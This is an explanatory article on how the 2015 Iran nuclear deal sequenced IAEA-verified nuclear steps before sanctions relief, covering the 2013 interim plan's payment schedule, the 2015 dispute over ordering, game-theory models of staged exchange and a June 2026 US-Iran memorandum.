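# Implementation Day in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal: verified nuclear steps before sanctions relief

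## The 2015 Iran nuclear deal and the problem of who moves first

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), better known as the Iran nuclear deal, is an agreement of 14 July 2015 in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and other governments agreed to lift sanctions. Most of the nuclear-related sanctions relief took effect on 16 January 2016, which the parties call Implementation Day. A five-page report issued that day by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear material and sites, triggered the relief. *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) confirmed that Iran had carried out a fixed list of nuclear steps.

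*Resolution 2231 (2015)*, adopted six months before Implementation Day, provided that the provisions of seven earlier UN Security Council resolutions on Iran would end once the Council received the IAEA's report, without another vote. The European Union had agreed to adopt its legal act in advance and let it take effect on Implementation Day. The United States had issued waivers in October 2015 that took effect after the Secretary of State confirmed that the IAEA had verified Iran's steps, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Guidance Relating to the Lifting of Certain U.S. Sanctions* (2016).

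### The parties and the bargain

Iran negotiated with six powers (China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the European Union. Under the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), Iran would run fewer centrifuges to enrich uranium, keep only a small stock of low-enriched uranium, rebuild a reactor that could have produced plutonium for weapons, and let the IAEA monitor far more of its nuclear programme. Most of these limits would last 10 or 15 years, and some of the monitoring would last 25. In return, the other parties would lift nuclear-related UN, EU and US sanctions. The parties described their measures as voluntary, but the Security Council's decisions in Resolution 2231 bound every UN member.

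The main dates are listed below. Those from 2018 to June 2025 come from the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November 2013 | Iran and the six powers agree the Joint Plan of Action, an interim deal that freezes parts of Iran's programme in return for limited relief |
| 14 July 2015 | The parties conclude the JCPOA in Vienna; the Security Council endorses it on 20 July |
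| 18 October 2015 | The JCPOA comes into effect and preparations begin (Adoption Day) |
| 16 January 2016 | The IAEA confirms Iran's first steps and the main relief takes effect (Implementation Day) |
| 8 May 2018 | President Trump announces that the United States is leaving the deal |
| July 2019 | The IAEA begins to find Iranian activities above the JCPOA's limits |
| February 2021 | Iran stops the extra monitoring that the JCPOA required |
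| June 2025 | Israel and the United States strike Iranian nuclear sites, and the IAEA withdraws its inspectors |
| September 2025 | The earlier UN sanctions return through snapback, a procedure in Resolution 2231 that needed no new vote in favour |

The last entry is contested. In a statement published by Eghtesad Online (2025), Iran said that Resolution 2231 and all its limits expired on schedule in October 2025. The permanent members of the Security Council were still arguing over the snapback a year later, according to Middle East Monitor's *Permanent 5 members clash in UN Security Council over Iran sanctions snapback* (2026).

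The JCPOA is effectively dead, and a second war began on 28 February 2026. When Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on 14 June to end the war, Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026) raised the question of whether anyone could legally deliver the economic relief Iran wanted. In October the IAEA still had no access to key Iranian sites, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

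### Enrichment and breakout time

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238. About 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the isotope that nuclear weapons and most power reactors depend on, and enrichment raises that share. Iran enriches uranium with centrifuges, machines that spin uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so Iran links 164 or 174 of them into a group called a cascade. Iran's basic model, the IR-1, derives from a Pakistani design and breaks down often.

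Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to less than 5% uranium-235, research reactors often use 20%, and weapons need about 90%. Most of the work of reaching 90% is done at the lower levels. For example, 1,000 atoms of natural uranium include about 7 of uranium-235. If the plant loses none of those 7, it must remove 800 of the other atoms to reach 3.5%, another 165 to reach 20%, and only about 27 more to reach 90%. The Arms Control Association's *Background and Status of Iran's Nuclear Program* puts the work needed to reach 20% at about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Iran had been making 20% uranium since 2010.

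Breakout time is the estimated time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, about 25 kg by the IAEA's estimate. It depends on the state's enrichment capacity, the size of its starting uranium stock, and how far that stock is already enriched. In 2014 most analysts put Iran's breakout time at two to three months, assuming it used its 10,200 operating IR-1 centrifuges and its existing stock of uranium enriched to 3.5%.

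The JCPOA reduced Iran's enrichment program to no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges enriching uranium to no more than 3.67%, and its stockpile to no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at that level. A stockpile of that size contains roughly 7 kg of uranium-235, about a third of the amount in one bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium, so Iran would also have had to enrich a lot of natural uranium to make a bomb. According to the Congressional Research Service, these limits together would keep Iran's breakout time at one year or more for at least ten years.

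Negotiators relied heavily on this estimate, but it covers only the time needed to produce the material for a bomb. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* points out that it leaves out the work of turning that material into a weapon. US intelligence agencies thought in 2015 that building the weapon would also take Iran about a year, and that Iran could do both at once. More seriously, the estimate assumes that Iran would use its declared plants, where inspectors would probably notice. The US government considered secret plants the likelier route. A longer breakout time therefore gives warning of a rush to produce bomb material at known sites, but very little protection against a hidden programme.

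### The plutonium route

A state can also build a bomb with about 8 kg of plutonium, which forms in uranium fuel as a reactor runs. A reactor that uses heavy water, in which a heavier form of hydrogen replaces the ordinary kind, can run on natural uranium, so a state can make plutonium without an enrichment plant. It then needs a reprocessing plant to separate the plutonium from the highly radioactive spent fuel.

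Iran was building a heavy-water reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium for a weapon. Under the JCPOA, Iran agreed to rebuild the reactor to a design that would not produce weapons-grade plutonium and to ship its spent fuel abroad. Iran also agreed to do no reprocessing, which separates plutonium from spent fuel, for 15 years, apart from some work on medical and industrial isotopes.

### What the IAEA can inspect

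Iran, like most states without nuclear weapons, has a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The agreement requires the state to declare its nuclear material and the facilities that handle it, and inspectors check whether the declaration is correct. As in an audit, they compare the plant's records with the state's reports and measure the material. They also install cameras and tamper-proof seals to monitor it between visits. Routine inspections focus on declared material and reach only certain "strategic points", the places through which the material should flow. The IAEA can ask for a special inspection if it considers its information inadequate.

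The Additional Protocol is a second legal document that widens this access. A state that applies it must give information about its whole nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste sites, and about related research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours' if they are already there for another inspection. They can also take environmental samples at undeclared locations, where traces of uranium may reveal hidden work. The Protocol is meant to let the IAEA draw conclusions about undeclared activities as well as declared ones. At the start of 2016 it was in force in 121 of the 174 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements, by the IAEA's count.

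Iran agreed to apply the Additional Protocol provisionally from Implementation Day and to accept further monitoring that only the JCPOA required, such as surveillance of the workshops that made centrifuge parts. In a follow-up report of 26 February 2016, the IAEA noted that its work under the Protocol had begun only on 16 January. When the IAEA issued the report that triggered sanctions relief, its inspectors could therefore confirm that Iran had completed the listed steps, but not yet that it had no secret nuclear activities. The JCPOA did not require that finding for the first round of relief.

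### Three sets of sanctions

"Lifting the sanctions" meant something different for each authority that had imposed them.

Between 2006 and 2015, the UN Security Council passed resolutions, which all UN members had to carry out, restricting trade with Iran in nuclear, missile and military goods and freezing the assets of listed people and companies. EU sanctions applied to European companies and banks and did much of the economic damage. They covered imports of Iranian oil and gas, bank transfers, insurance, shipping, and access to the messaging system that banks use for international payments.

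Much of the later argument about relief depends on the difference between primary and secondary US sanctions. Primary sanctions forbid Americans and American companies to deal with Iran. Secondary sanctions penalize non-American firms that do business with Iran, even when that business takes place wholly outside US jurisdiction. A German bank that financed an Iranian oil sale, for instance, violated no US prohibition but risked losing access to the US banking system.

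On Implementation Day the United States lifted the nuclear-related secondary sanctions but kept most of the primary ones. The U.S. Department of the Treasury listed three exceptions for trade that US law would otherwise bar: sales of passenger aircraft, business by the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and imports of Iranian carpets and food. Washington also kept its powers to impose sanctions over terrorism, human rights and ballistic missiles. An Asian refinery could now buy Iranian oil without risking a US penalty, provided it avoided anyone still on a US sanctions list, but an American refinery still could not buy Iranian oil.

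### Why neither side wanted to go first

Iran wanted to sell its oil and use the international banking system. The six powers wanted a longer breakout time and better monitoring of Iran's nuclear programme. Both could gain from an exchange, but each had reason to fear that the other would take the benefits and then fail to do its own part.

If Iran goes first, it ships out its uranium and dismantles its centrifuges before it gets any sanctions relief. If the United States then finds a reason to keep the sanctions, Iran has given up its main source of leverage for nothing. If the six powers go first, Iran receives oil money and signs contracts with foreign firms while its centrifuges are still running. The coalition that enforced the sanctions may then be hard to put back together.

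This fear can block a deal that both sides want. Suppose each side values what it receives at 3 and what it gives up at 2. If both perform, each gains 1. If only the first mover performs, it loses 2 and the second mover gains 3. The second mover therefore does better by not performing. The first mover can foresee this, so neither side moves and both end up with nothing. Governments that expect to deal with each other again, or that care about their reputation, have some reason to keep their word. But Iran and the United States had gone more than three decades without diplomatic relations, and neither had much confidence that such incentives would restrain the other.

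The danger also depends on how quickly a party can undo a step and how much it loses by doing so. If the first mover in the example can undo its step at a loss of 0.5, a broken promise leaves it 0.5 worse off instead of 2, and the other side no longer keeps its gain. Reversible steps are therefore safer to take first, but they are worth less to the other side than permanent ones.

The JCPOA contained both reversible and irreversible steps. Iran could reinstall a stored centrifuge, but it could not reuse the Arak reactor's core vessel once workers had filled its openings with concrete. A US president could withdraw a sanctions waiver, but nobody could recover oil revenue that Iran had already spent.

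House buyers face a smaller version of the same problem, and many solve it with escrow. The buyer pays a neutral agent, who passes the money to the seller only when the title documents are in order. The agent applies a verification condition, a rule that releases a benefit only when a named body confirms that named steps are complete. The payment is also easier to reverse before the release, when the agent can return the money, than afterwards, when the buyer would have to go to court.

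The JCPOA named the IAEA as the body that would verify Iran's nuclear steps, and eleven numbered paragraphs of an annex identified those steps. The comparison with escrow works best for the UN sanctions, because the Security Council had already voted to lift them once the IAEA reported that Iran had taken the steps. It works less well for the US sanctions, because no neutral agent held that relief and the US government kept the power to take it back.

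Either side could still stop performing after Implementation Day, because Iran had to respect its limits for years and the other parties had to keep the sanctions lifted. The snapback procedure addressed the risk that Iran would stop. Any state in the deal could notify the Security Council of what it considered significant non-performance, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, a vote that any permanent member could veto. Iran had no comparable procedure against the United States. It could only state on the record, as it did, that it would treat a return of the sanctions as grounds to stop performing its own commitments.

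On paper, the JCPOA avoided the question of who moves first by having Iran's verified measures and the lifting of sanctions take place "simultaneously". But removing thousands of centrifuges takes weeks, while a waiver can take effect instantly. Between 18 October 2015 and 16 January 2016, Iran did the physical work while IAEA inspectors monitored it, and the European Union and the United States prepared legal acts that did not yet apply. Iran's measures were therefore front-loaded, meaning that Iran had to complete them before it received the main benefit. If Washington had refused at the last moment, Iran would have had a disabled reactor core, a much smaller stock of uranium, and no sanctions relief beyond the limited amount that the 2013 interim deal already provided.

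## A first exchange in instalments: the 2013 Joint Plan of Action

Two years before Implementation Day, the same parties tried a smaller exchange. They agreed the Joint Plan of Action in Geneva on 24 November 2013 and began to apply it on 20 January 2014. Iran froze much of its nuclear programme and eliminated its stock of uranium gas enriched to nearly 20%. In return, the other parties temporarily suspended some sanctions and gave Iran access to $4.2 billion of its own oil revenue in eight payments. The plan was meant to last six months while the parties negotiated the larger deal, but they extended it repeatedly and it ran for two years.

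### What Iran froze, diluted and converted

When the plan took effect, Iran held 209.1 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas enriched to nearly 20%. It had already turned other near-20% material into oxide. If all its near-20% uranium had still been gas, Iran could have enriched it further to make enough material for one weapon, according to *Iran*, a Congressional Research Service briefing (Katzman, Kerr and colleagues, 2015).

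Iran agreed to dilute half of the gas to no more than 5% within three months and to convert the other half to uranium oxide within six. Iran could not enrich the oxide further without first converting it back to gas, and it promised not to build a production line for that conversion.

Inspectors could track this work by weight. The IAEA's *Status of Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2014) recorded that Iran had diluted 74.6 kg by 15 March. Iran finished diluting the required half, 104.56 kg, by 14 April. In a report that August, the IAEA accounted for the rest. Iran had fed 100 kg into the conversion process and diluted another 3.81 kg of residue left in cylinders. A further 0.63 kg was under IAEA seal as reference material for instruments, and 0.1 kg was in samples taken by inspectors. With the half diluted by April, these amounts total 209.1 kg, which matches the starting stock.

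Most of Iran's other commitments were promises not to do certain things. It could keep enriching to 5% in the centrifuges already doing so, but could not feed gas into the others. According to Katzman and colleagues' figures, this left about 9,600 installed centrifuges idle at the two main plants, Natanz and Fordow. Iran could build new centrifuges only to replace damaged ones. It could not bring fuel or heavy water to the Arak reactor or install the reactor's remaining components.

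Iran also let inspectors into Natanz and Fordow every day instead of every few weeks, and into Arak at least monthly. The inspectors gained "managed access" to centrifuge workshops and uranium mines, which let Iran protect sensitive information during visits. Iran could have restarted its idle centrifuges fairly easily, but replacing the diluted gas would have taken more work because it required further enrichment.

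### The payment schedule

The $4.2 billion already belonged to Iran. A 2012 US law had pushed countries that bought Iranian oil to pay into accounts on their own territory, from which Iran could not freely move the money. Iran could not access about 80% of its roughly $100 billion in foreign holdings.

On 16 January 2014, the White House published a schedule for releasing part of this money, which the United States Institute of Peace reprinted on its web page *White House* (2014). The U.S. Treasury Department's *Frequently Asked Questions Relating to the Temporary Sanctions Relief* (2014) gave the same dates and amounts. The running total and the weights in kilograms below are calculated from the published figures.

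| Due in 2014 | Amount | Running total | Verified progress on which the payment depended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | $550 million | $550 million | No separate milestone |
| 1 March | $450 million | $1.0 billion | IAEA confirms that Iran has diluted half of the gas it must dilute (about 52 kg) |
| 7 March | $550 million | $1.55 billion | No separate milestone |
| 10 April | $550 million | $2.1 billion | No separate milestone |
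| 15 April | $450 million | $2.55 billion | IAEA confirms that Iran has diluted all of the gas it must dilute (about 105 kg) |
| 14 May | $550 million | $3.1 billion | No separate milestone |
| 17 June | $550 million | $3.65 billion | No separate milestone |
| 20 July | $550 million | $4.2 billion | IAEA confirms that Iran has fulfilled all of its commitments |

Every payment depended generally on Iran keeping its commitments, but only $1.45 billion, about a third of the money, depended on a specific confirmation from the IAEA. Iran received the rest for keeping its nuclear programme frozen. The six powers also held back $550 million until the last day to give Iran a reason to comply to the end.

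The IAEA neither held this money nor ordered its release. The US Treasury Department warned foreign banks that they risked sanctions if they released an instalment without direct written notice from the US government, so Iran received nothing unless Washington sent that notice.

The rest of the relief was smaller. The United States and the EU suspended sanctions on Iran's petrochemical exports and its trade in gold and other precious metals, and the United States also suspended sanctions on the car industry. Washington agreed to license spare parts for civil aircraft, stopped pressing Iran's six remaining oil customers to buy less, and helped set up a payment channel for food, medicine and student tuition. The White House valued the whole package, including the $4.2 billion, at $6–7 billion.

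Companies could use these suspensions only for business they began and finished within the six months. The U.S. Treasury Department gave the example of a contract for car kits signed on 25 January for delivery on 25 July. The delivery could incur sanctions, because the relief expired on 20 July.

### The IAEA's monthly reports

On the morning of 20 January 2014, the IAEA reported on the steps that Iran had promised to take by then, such as stopping production of uranium enriched to nearly 20%. US and EU officials reviewed the report, decided that Iran had done what it promised, and suspended sanctions that day as the first release of relief, according to a US statement in Iran Watch's *Implementation of the Joint Plan of Action* (2014). The parties had needed seven weeks after the Geneva agreement to settle the technical details, partly because so many of the steps fell on the first day,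 as a US official explained in Iran Watch's *Background Briefing on the Implementation Plan of the P5+1*.

From then on the IAEA reported roughly once a month. Each report covered the same commitments in nearly the same order, so governments could compare reports to see what had changed. Between the reports of March and August 2014, for instance, the amount of uranium gas enriched to nearly 20% that had been fed into conversion rose from 31.7 kg to 100 kg. The inspectors also recorded delays, noting in March that Iran had not begun converting its newly made 5% uranium because the conversion plant was unfinished.

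The reports gave the parties a shared set of facts, and the governments decided whether those facts satisfied the terms. A Joint Commission of Iran, the six powers and the EU met at least monthly to deal with any problems. The reporting dates did not match the payment dates. The second dilution payment was due on 15 April, but the IAEA issued that month's report on 17 April, so either the governments had heard from the inspectors earlier or the payment had to wait a little.

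### Extensions, and the end of the plan

The negotiators did not reach a full agreement by 20 July 2014, and on 24 July the parties told the IAEA that they had extended the plan to 24 November. Iran also agreed to make 25 kg of its near-20% oxide into reactor fuel, which would be even harder to turn back into weapons material, and to dilute its stock of uranium enriched to less than 2%. In return it gained access to another $2.8 billion. The US *Summary of Understandings Related to the Implementation and Extension* (Iran Watch, 2014) described this sum as the original amount prorated for four months.

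On 24 November 2014 the parties extended the plan again, to 30 June 2015. Iran continued to receive $700 million a month, the same rate it had received on average since the start. At that rate the releases would have reached about $12 billion by the end of June 2015.

The extensions became shorter in the last weeks of negotiation. On 30 June the parties asked the IAEA to keep monitoring "until further communication", but the U.S. Treasury and State Departments' *Guidance on the Continuation of Certain Temporary Sanctions Relief* (2015) extended the US relief by only seven days. The departments then added three days on 7 July and three more on 10 July.

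When the parties concluded the JCPOA on 14 July, they extended the interim plan until Implementation Day. Iran would continue to receive agreed instalments, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Frequently Asked Questions Relating to the Continuation of Certain Temporary Sanctions Relief* (2015). It therefore still had some income from the interim deal while it carried out the much larger steps that the JCPOA required in advance.

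The IAEA report that triggered the main relief on 16 January 2016 also ended the interim plan. Three days later, Iran and the six powers told the IAEA in a letter that the plan was no longer in effect because Iran had completed the preparatory steps for the JCPOA. The IAEA issued its closing report on 20 January, two years to the day after the plan began. The UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2016) reproduces both documents.

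### Did Iran keep to the terms?

Iran met its commitments on the near-20% gas and the freeze at the main sites. The IAEA confirmed in its closing report that Iran had not enriched uranium above 5% at any declared facility since the plan took effect, and had made no further advances at Natanz, Fordow or Arak. The finding did not cover undeclared sites.

Iran's record on uranium enriched to less than 5% was more mixed. It could keep making this material, but it had promised to convert any new production to oxide, and its stock of gas had to be back under a cap at the end of the period. Iran had promised the conversion plant for December 2013 but completed it in May 2014, by which time the stock had grown from about 7,600 kg to 8,475 kg, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Joint Plan of Action* (2014).

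The matter became a public dispute in June 2015, a month before the final deal. Albright and Kelleher-Vergantini (2015) reported in *Iran's Stock of Less than Five Percent Low Enriched Uranium* that Iran had fed 2,720 kg of gas into the plant, none of it since November, and had produced only about 150 kg of uranium dioxide. The Japan Times (2015) reported that Iran's stock of gas had fallen to 7,537 kg by the end of June, below the ceiling of about 7,650 kg. But the Institute for Science and International Security (2015), which also published Albright and Kelleher-Vergantini's analysis, calculated that only 9% of the newly made material had become uranium dioxide.

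According to Albright and Kelleher-Vergantini, the State Department held that Iran met the requirement once it fed the gas into the plant. They objected that this was only part of what the text required. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *IAEA Report Shows Iran Not Yet Compliant with Interim Nuclear Pact* likewise argued that Iran had to complete the conversion, not just begin it.

The critics had the better reading of the text, which says Iran will "convert to oxide" the new gas. The security risk was smaller than the 9% figure suggests, because Iran had brought the amount of gas available for further enrichment back under the cap. Iran also did most of the remaining conversion later. By 16 January 2016 the plant had produced dioxide containing 2,676 kg of uranium, according to the IAEA's closing report. The gas Iran had fed in contained 2,904 kg, by the count of the Institute for Science and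 International Security (2016), so about 92% had come out as dioxide. The parties could have avoided the argument by specifying how much dioxide Iran had to produce and by when.

### Did the money arrive, and could Iran use it?

The early payments came roughly on schedule. Trend, an Azerbaijani news agency, reported that by 17 April 2014 Iran had received $2.55 billion, the amount then due, in four payments from Japan and one from South Korea.

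Iran wanted the last three payments to come from India, which fell behind schedule because it had no banking channel for sending the money. India made its first payment in June, although it was due on 14 May, and its second on 8 July, three weeks late. Dawn (2014) reported that the money was eventually sent through the central bank of the United Arab Emirates and that Iran received it in Emirati dirhams. According to Shana, the Iranian oil ministry's news agency, the full $2.8 billion arrived during the first extension, with the last instalments going to accounts in Oman and the Emirates.

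Iran had more trouble getting at the money. Akbar Torkan, an adviser to President Rouhani, said at the end of May 2014 that Iran had been able to withdraw less than half of it, according to Trend's *Iran hampered over release of frozen oil revenues, says official* (2014). By then, $3.1 billion of the $4.2 billion had fallen due. Torkan blamed complicated procedures and continuing US banking sanctions. Some Western officials blamed Iran for sometimes being slow to tell banks where to send the money and how it would be used, according to International Business Times. Both explanations may be true, since a bank worried about sanctions would want precise instructions before transferring money.

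Suspending the trade sanctions brought in even less. According to Katzman and colleagues, the US forecast about $2.5 billion over six months from the sectors opened to trade, but Iran earned about $400 million from petrochemicals and cars. Banks, shippers and insurers mostly stayed away. Farhad Alavi, a sanctions lawyer, asked in The New York Times' *Sanctions Are Eased; Iran Sees Little Relief* (2014) why a German bank would rework its compliance policies for a change that might last six months. The relief was easy to withdraw because it was short, but this also made it hard to use. Banks remained cautious even after 2016, when the relief was much broader.

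### Did the relief weaken the pressure on Iran?

The plan's critics in Washington feared that Iran was getting too much. Mark Dubowitz, head of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which favoured tougher sanctions, made this case to the US Senate two weeks after the plan took effect. In *Negotiations on Iran's Nuclear Program* (Dubowitz, 2014), he argued that sanctions worked largely through fear, which companies would lose once they expected further relief. Iran's economy would then recover, he said, and its leaders would have less reason to accept a final deal.

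Some figures supported his argument. Iran could freely use only about $20 billion of its reserves before the deal, so by his estimate a $7 billion package increased its usable reserves by 35%. The rial, Iran's currency, had gained 18% on the black market in the two months after the Geneva agreement. Oil exports also rose to 1.65 million barrels a day in February 2014, above the limit of about one million that Washington had described. The administration replied that the average over six months would be closer to one million.

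The pressure eased less than he predicted. By July 2014 the rial had fallen about 7% since the Geneva agreement, according to the US summary on Iran Watch, although that figure may be based on a different exchange rate. The main oil and banking sanctions stayed in force. US officials expected them to cost Iran $15 billion in oil revenue during the four-month extension, more than five times what it would receive in released funds.

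Katzman and colleagues report that Iran's economy, which shrank by about 5% in 2013, grew by about 1% in 2014, largely because of the sanctions relief. Despite this improvement, Iran accepted far stricter limits in July 2015. It is unclear from the record whether heavier pressure would have produced better terms or ended the talks.

The critics also objected that Iran kept enriching, and it did, producing about 4,000 kg of low-enriched uranium gas between January 2014 and May 2015. At the Senate hearing where Dubowitz testified, one senator wanted relief only for concessions that would set the programme back by a year or more, "not by a month or two" (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, 2014).

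The plan's defenders could point to the cap on the stock of uranium gas, the idle centrifuges and the end of enrichment to near 20%. Antony Blinken, then deputy national security adviser, estimated that the plan added "probably several months" to the time Iran would need to make material for a weapon. Mark Fitzpatrick of the International Institute for Strategic Studies told VOA (2014) that even an extended interim deal benefited Western countries as long as it capped the programme. These limits were a reasonable return on $700 million a month for a temporary arrangement, but the plan would have been a poor permanent settlement because Iran kept all of its centrifuges.

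### What a small exchange can test

Neither side risked much on any one payment. The largest instalment was about half of one percent of Iran's blocked funds, and Iran could have resumed enriching to 20% if the payments had stopped. This made the plan a weak test of good faith, since a government that meant to cheat on the larger deal would still have had reason to comply with the interim plan.

The instalments let the parties test whether the exchange worked in practice. Inspectors had to measure a stock of gas and account for all of it, officials had to turn a technical report into a decision, and banks had to move money they had spent years avoiding. The parties could watch this happen each month and correct what went wrong. A single large exchange would have given them only one attempt, with most of what they were trading already at stake.

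For example, a missing bank channel held up $550 million in payments from India for a few weeks, but the parties found a way around it through the Emirates while the rest of the plan continued. If the same problem had first appeared when Iran had already dismantled its centrifuges and was waiting for tens of billions of dollars, Tehran could easily have taken the delay for a broken promise.

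## Choosing the order: steps first, relief first, or both at once

By the spring of 2015 the negotiators had settled much of what each side would give, but not the order. Iran wanted the other parties to lift the sanctions as soon as they reached a deal. The United States wanted Iran to take its nuclear steps first and the IAEA to verify them.

### The dispute of 2015

On 2 April 2015, after talks in Lausanne, Iran and the six powers announced the outline of an agreement. In a fact sheet issued that day, the White House said that the US and EU would suspend their nuclear-related sanctions after the IAEA verified Iran's key steps. President Obama told reporters that the relief would come in phases. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, dismissed the fact sheet as spin.

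Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, who had the last word on any deal, replied in a speech on 9 April, demanding that all sanctions end on the day of the agreement. He argued that Iran had negotiated to get rid of the sanctions, so the talks would be pointless if lifting them depended on a further process. President Hassan Rouhani made a slightly different demand the same day, that all economic sanctions end on the first day of implementation. Months could pass between agreement and implementation, giving Iran time to do the physical work.

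On 23 June, Khamenei called for the economic sanctions to be lifted at signing and the rest at reasonable intervals. He rejected a sequence in which the sanctions ended only after Iran had acted and the IAEA had confirmed it. Obama had been more flexible in April about how relief would be structured, saying that his main concern was being able to restore the sanctions quickly if Iran broke the deal and that the timing of relief would need creative negotiation.

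As a compromise, the EU and the United States adopted binding legal acts early, but these took effect only when inspectors had verified Iran's nuclear steps. Iran's leaders could tell their public that the other side had made legal commitments before Iran finished those steps, and that most economic sanctions had been lifted in one day. The Obama administration could tell Congress that Iran had received none of the main relief before the inspectors' confirmation.

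The United States largely got the order it wanted, and Iran got most of the relief at once instead of over several years. Implementation Day had no fixed date, so Iran could bring the relief forward by completing its nuclear steps faster.

### Why a party keeps going

The economist Thomas Schelling discussed this kind of problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Two parties who don't trust each other with one large promise may manage a series of small ones, because each wants to preserve the later exchanges. A party continues as long as the remaining exchanges are worth more to it than stopping now.

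In the earlier example of one large exchange, the first mover (A) and the second mover (B) each valued what they received at 3 and what they gave up at 2, and B did better by not performing.

Now suppose they split the exchange into four equal rounds. In each round A gives up 0.5 to deliver an instalment worth 0.75 to B, and B then does the same for A. Each completed round leaves both sides 0.25 better off. In the first round B could save 0.5 by stopping, but it would lose three more rounds worth 0.25 each, or 0.75 in all, so it delivers its instalment. In the second round the saving and the loss are both 0.5. In the third and fourth rounds B gains by stopping.

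A can foresee that B will not perform in round four, so A will not begin it. That makes round three the last round, so A will not begin that one either, and the same reasoning rules out rounds two and one. Splitting the exchange reduces A's largest possible loss from 2 to 0.5, but two parties who both reason this way will still not trade.

B therefore needs an incentive beyond the last step itself, either a benefit that continues only if B has performed or a penalty if it has not. The table shows B's choice when the continuing benefit is worth 0.6.

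| B's decision | B's saving if it stops | Value to B of later rounds | Later rounds plus the continuing benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 of 4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.35 |
| Round 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| Round 3 of 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Round 4 of 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 |
| One large exchange | 2.0 | 0 | 0.60 |

B now performs in every round, so A can safely begin. The same benefit would be far too small to make B perform in the single large exchange, where it would have to exceed 2. In general, with *n* equal rounds, the continuing benefit must exceed 2/*n*.

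The value of the benefit also depends on events outside the deal. If there is a one-in-four chance that a war will wipe out the benefit whatever B does, B can expect only 0.45 from it. That is less than the 0.5 B saves by stopping in the last round, so the exchange unravels again.

Permanent steps make the problem harder. In *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (2002), the economists Ben Lockwood and Jonathan Thomas modelled two parties who can increase their cooperation but never reduce it, so each can punish a cheat only by refusing to give more. They proved that cooperation has to build up gradually. When costs and benefits change smoothly, it also stays below the level that would be best for both, because near the end neither side has much left to withhold.

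Joel Watson, another economist, studied the fear that the other party never meant to cooperate. In *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999) and a companion paper of 2002, he showed that two parties who want to cooperate can do so even if each thinks the other is probably a cheat, provided that the stakes start low enough. A cheat then gains little by betraying its partner early. But if the stakes rise too quickly, a cheat has a reason to behave well and wait for a bigger gain.

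In practice, negotiators can split a deal into only so many rounds. A partial waiver is no use to a bank that fears losing its US accounts. Each extra round also needs its own inspection and political decision, which gives opponents at home another chance to stop the exchange.

After two years of small instalments, the JCPOA set up one very large exchange in which Iran acted first. The other side had reason to keep its word mostly because it wanted Iran to comply in the future. If Washington had refused the relief in January 2016, it would have risked losing ten to fifteen years of limits and inspections. Once the relief had arrived, Iran could keep selling oil if it complied, and the penalty for breaking the deal was snapback, the return of sanctions.

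### Too early, or only a promise?

Critics on both sides attacked the order, for opposite reasons.

Critics in Israel and the United States said that Iran got too much relief too early. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, called the relief a jackpot for Iran on the day the parties concluded the deal. The critics argued that after Implementation Day Iran would have most of what it wanted, while the six powers would still be waiting for most of what they wanted from Iran. The powers could threaten to take the relief back but would have little more to offer, and the threat would weaken as European companies signed contracts and Iran rebuilt its reserves. The limits on Iran's nuclear program would also expire, and Senator Chuck Schumer, a Democrat who opposed the deal, said that an Iranian government set on a weapon needed only to be patient. On this view, the powers should have released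 the money over years, as Iran kept within the limits.

Iran kept to the enrichment limits until July 2019, more than a year after the United States left the deal, so early relief did not lead it to break them. But we can't tell from those three and a half years what Iran would have done as the limits neared their end, which worried critics more. The critics' alternative of spreading relief over years also had a serious weakness, because it would have left companies with the same doubts that had kept them away from the interim plan's relief.

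In Iran, critics said the country had made physical concessions in exchange for a promise. Hossein Shariatmadari, the editor of the hard-line newspaper *Kayhan*, said after Lausanne that Iran had traded a saddled horse for a broken bridle. Iran was to ship out uranium and fill a reactor vessel with concrete, and in return it would get permissions. A US waiver allowed a foreign bank to deal with Iran but did not oblige it to, and a later president could withdraw the waiver. Gibson Dunn's *The U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, confirms that permission was not enough for many firms, which held back after 2016 because of legal uncertainty, financing problems and the risk that the sanctions would return, as they did in 2018.

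The Iranian critics therefore predicted the outcome better, but Khamenei's remedy, sanctions relief at signing, would not have prevented it. A waiver that took effect in July 2015 would have been just as easy to revoke in 2018 as one that took effect in January 2016. Earlier relief would only have given Iran six more months of revenue and a chance to see whether Washington delivered before Iran dismantled anything.

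### Oil first: the memorandum of June 2026

Eleven years later, the two governments tried an order closer to the one Khamenei had asked for. The 2026 war had closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil normally leaves the Persian Gulf, and the US Navy was blockading Iran. Pakistan's prime minister announced a memorandum of understanding on 14 June, and Presidents Trump and Pezeshkian signed it on 17 June. NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026) gives the text, which has 14 short paragraphs. The table lists the main steps in order.

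| When | United States | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| On signing | Stop fighting, begin to lift the blockade, issue waivers for Iranian oil exports | Stop fighting, begin to let commercial ships through the strait, leave its nuclear programme as it was |
| Within 30 days | End the blockade | Restore shipping through the strait |
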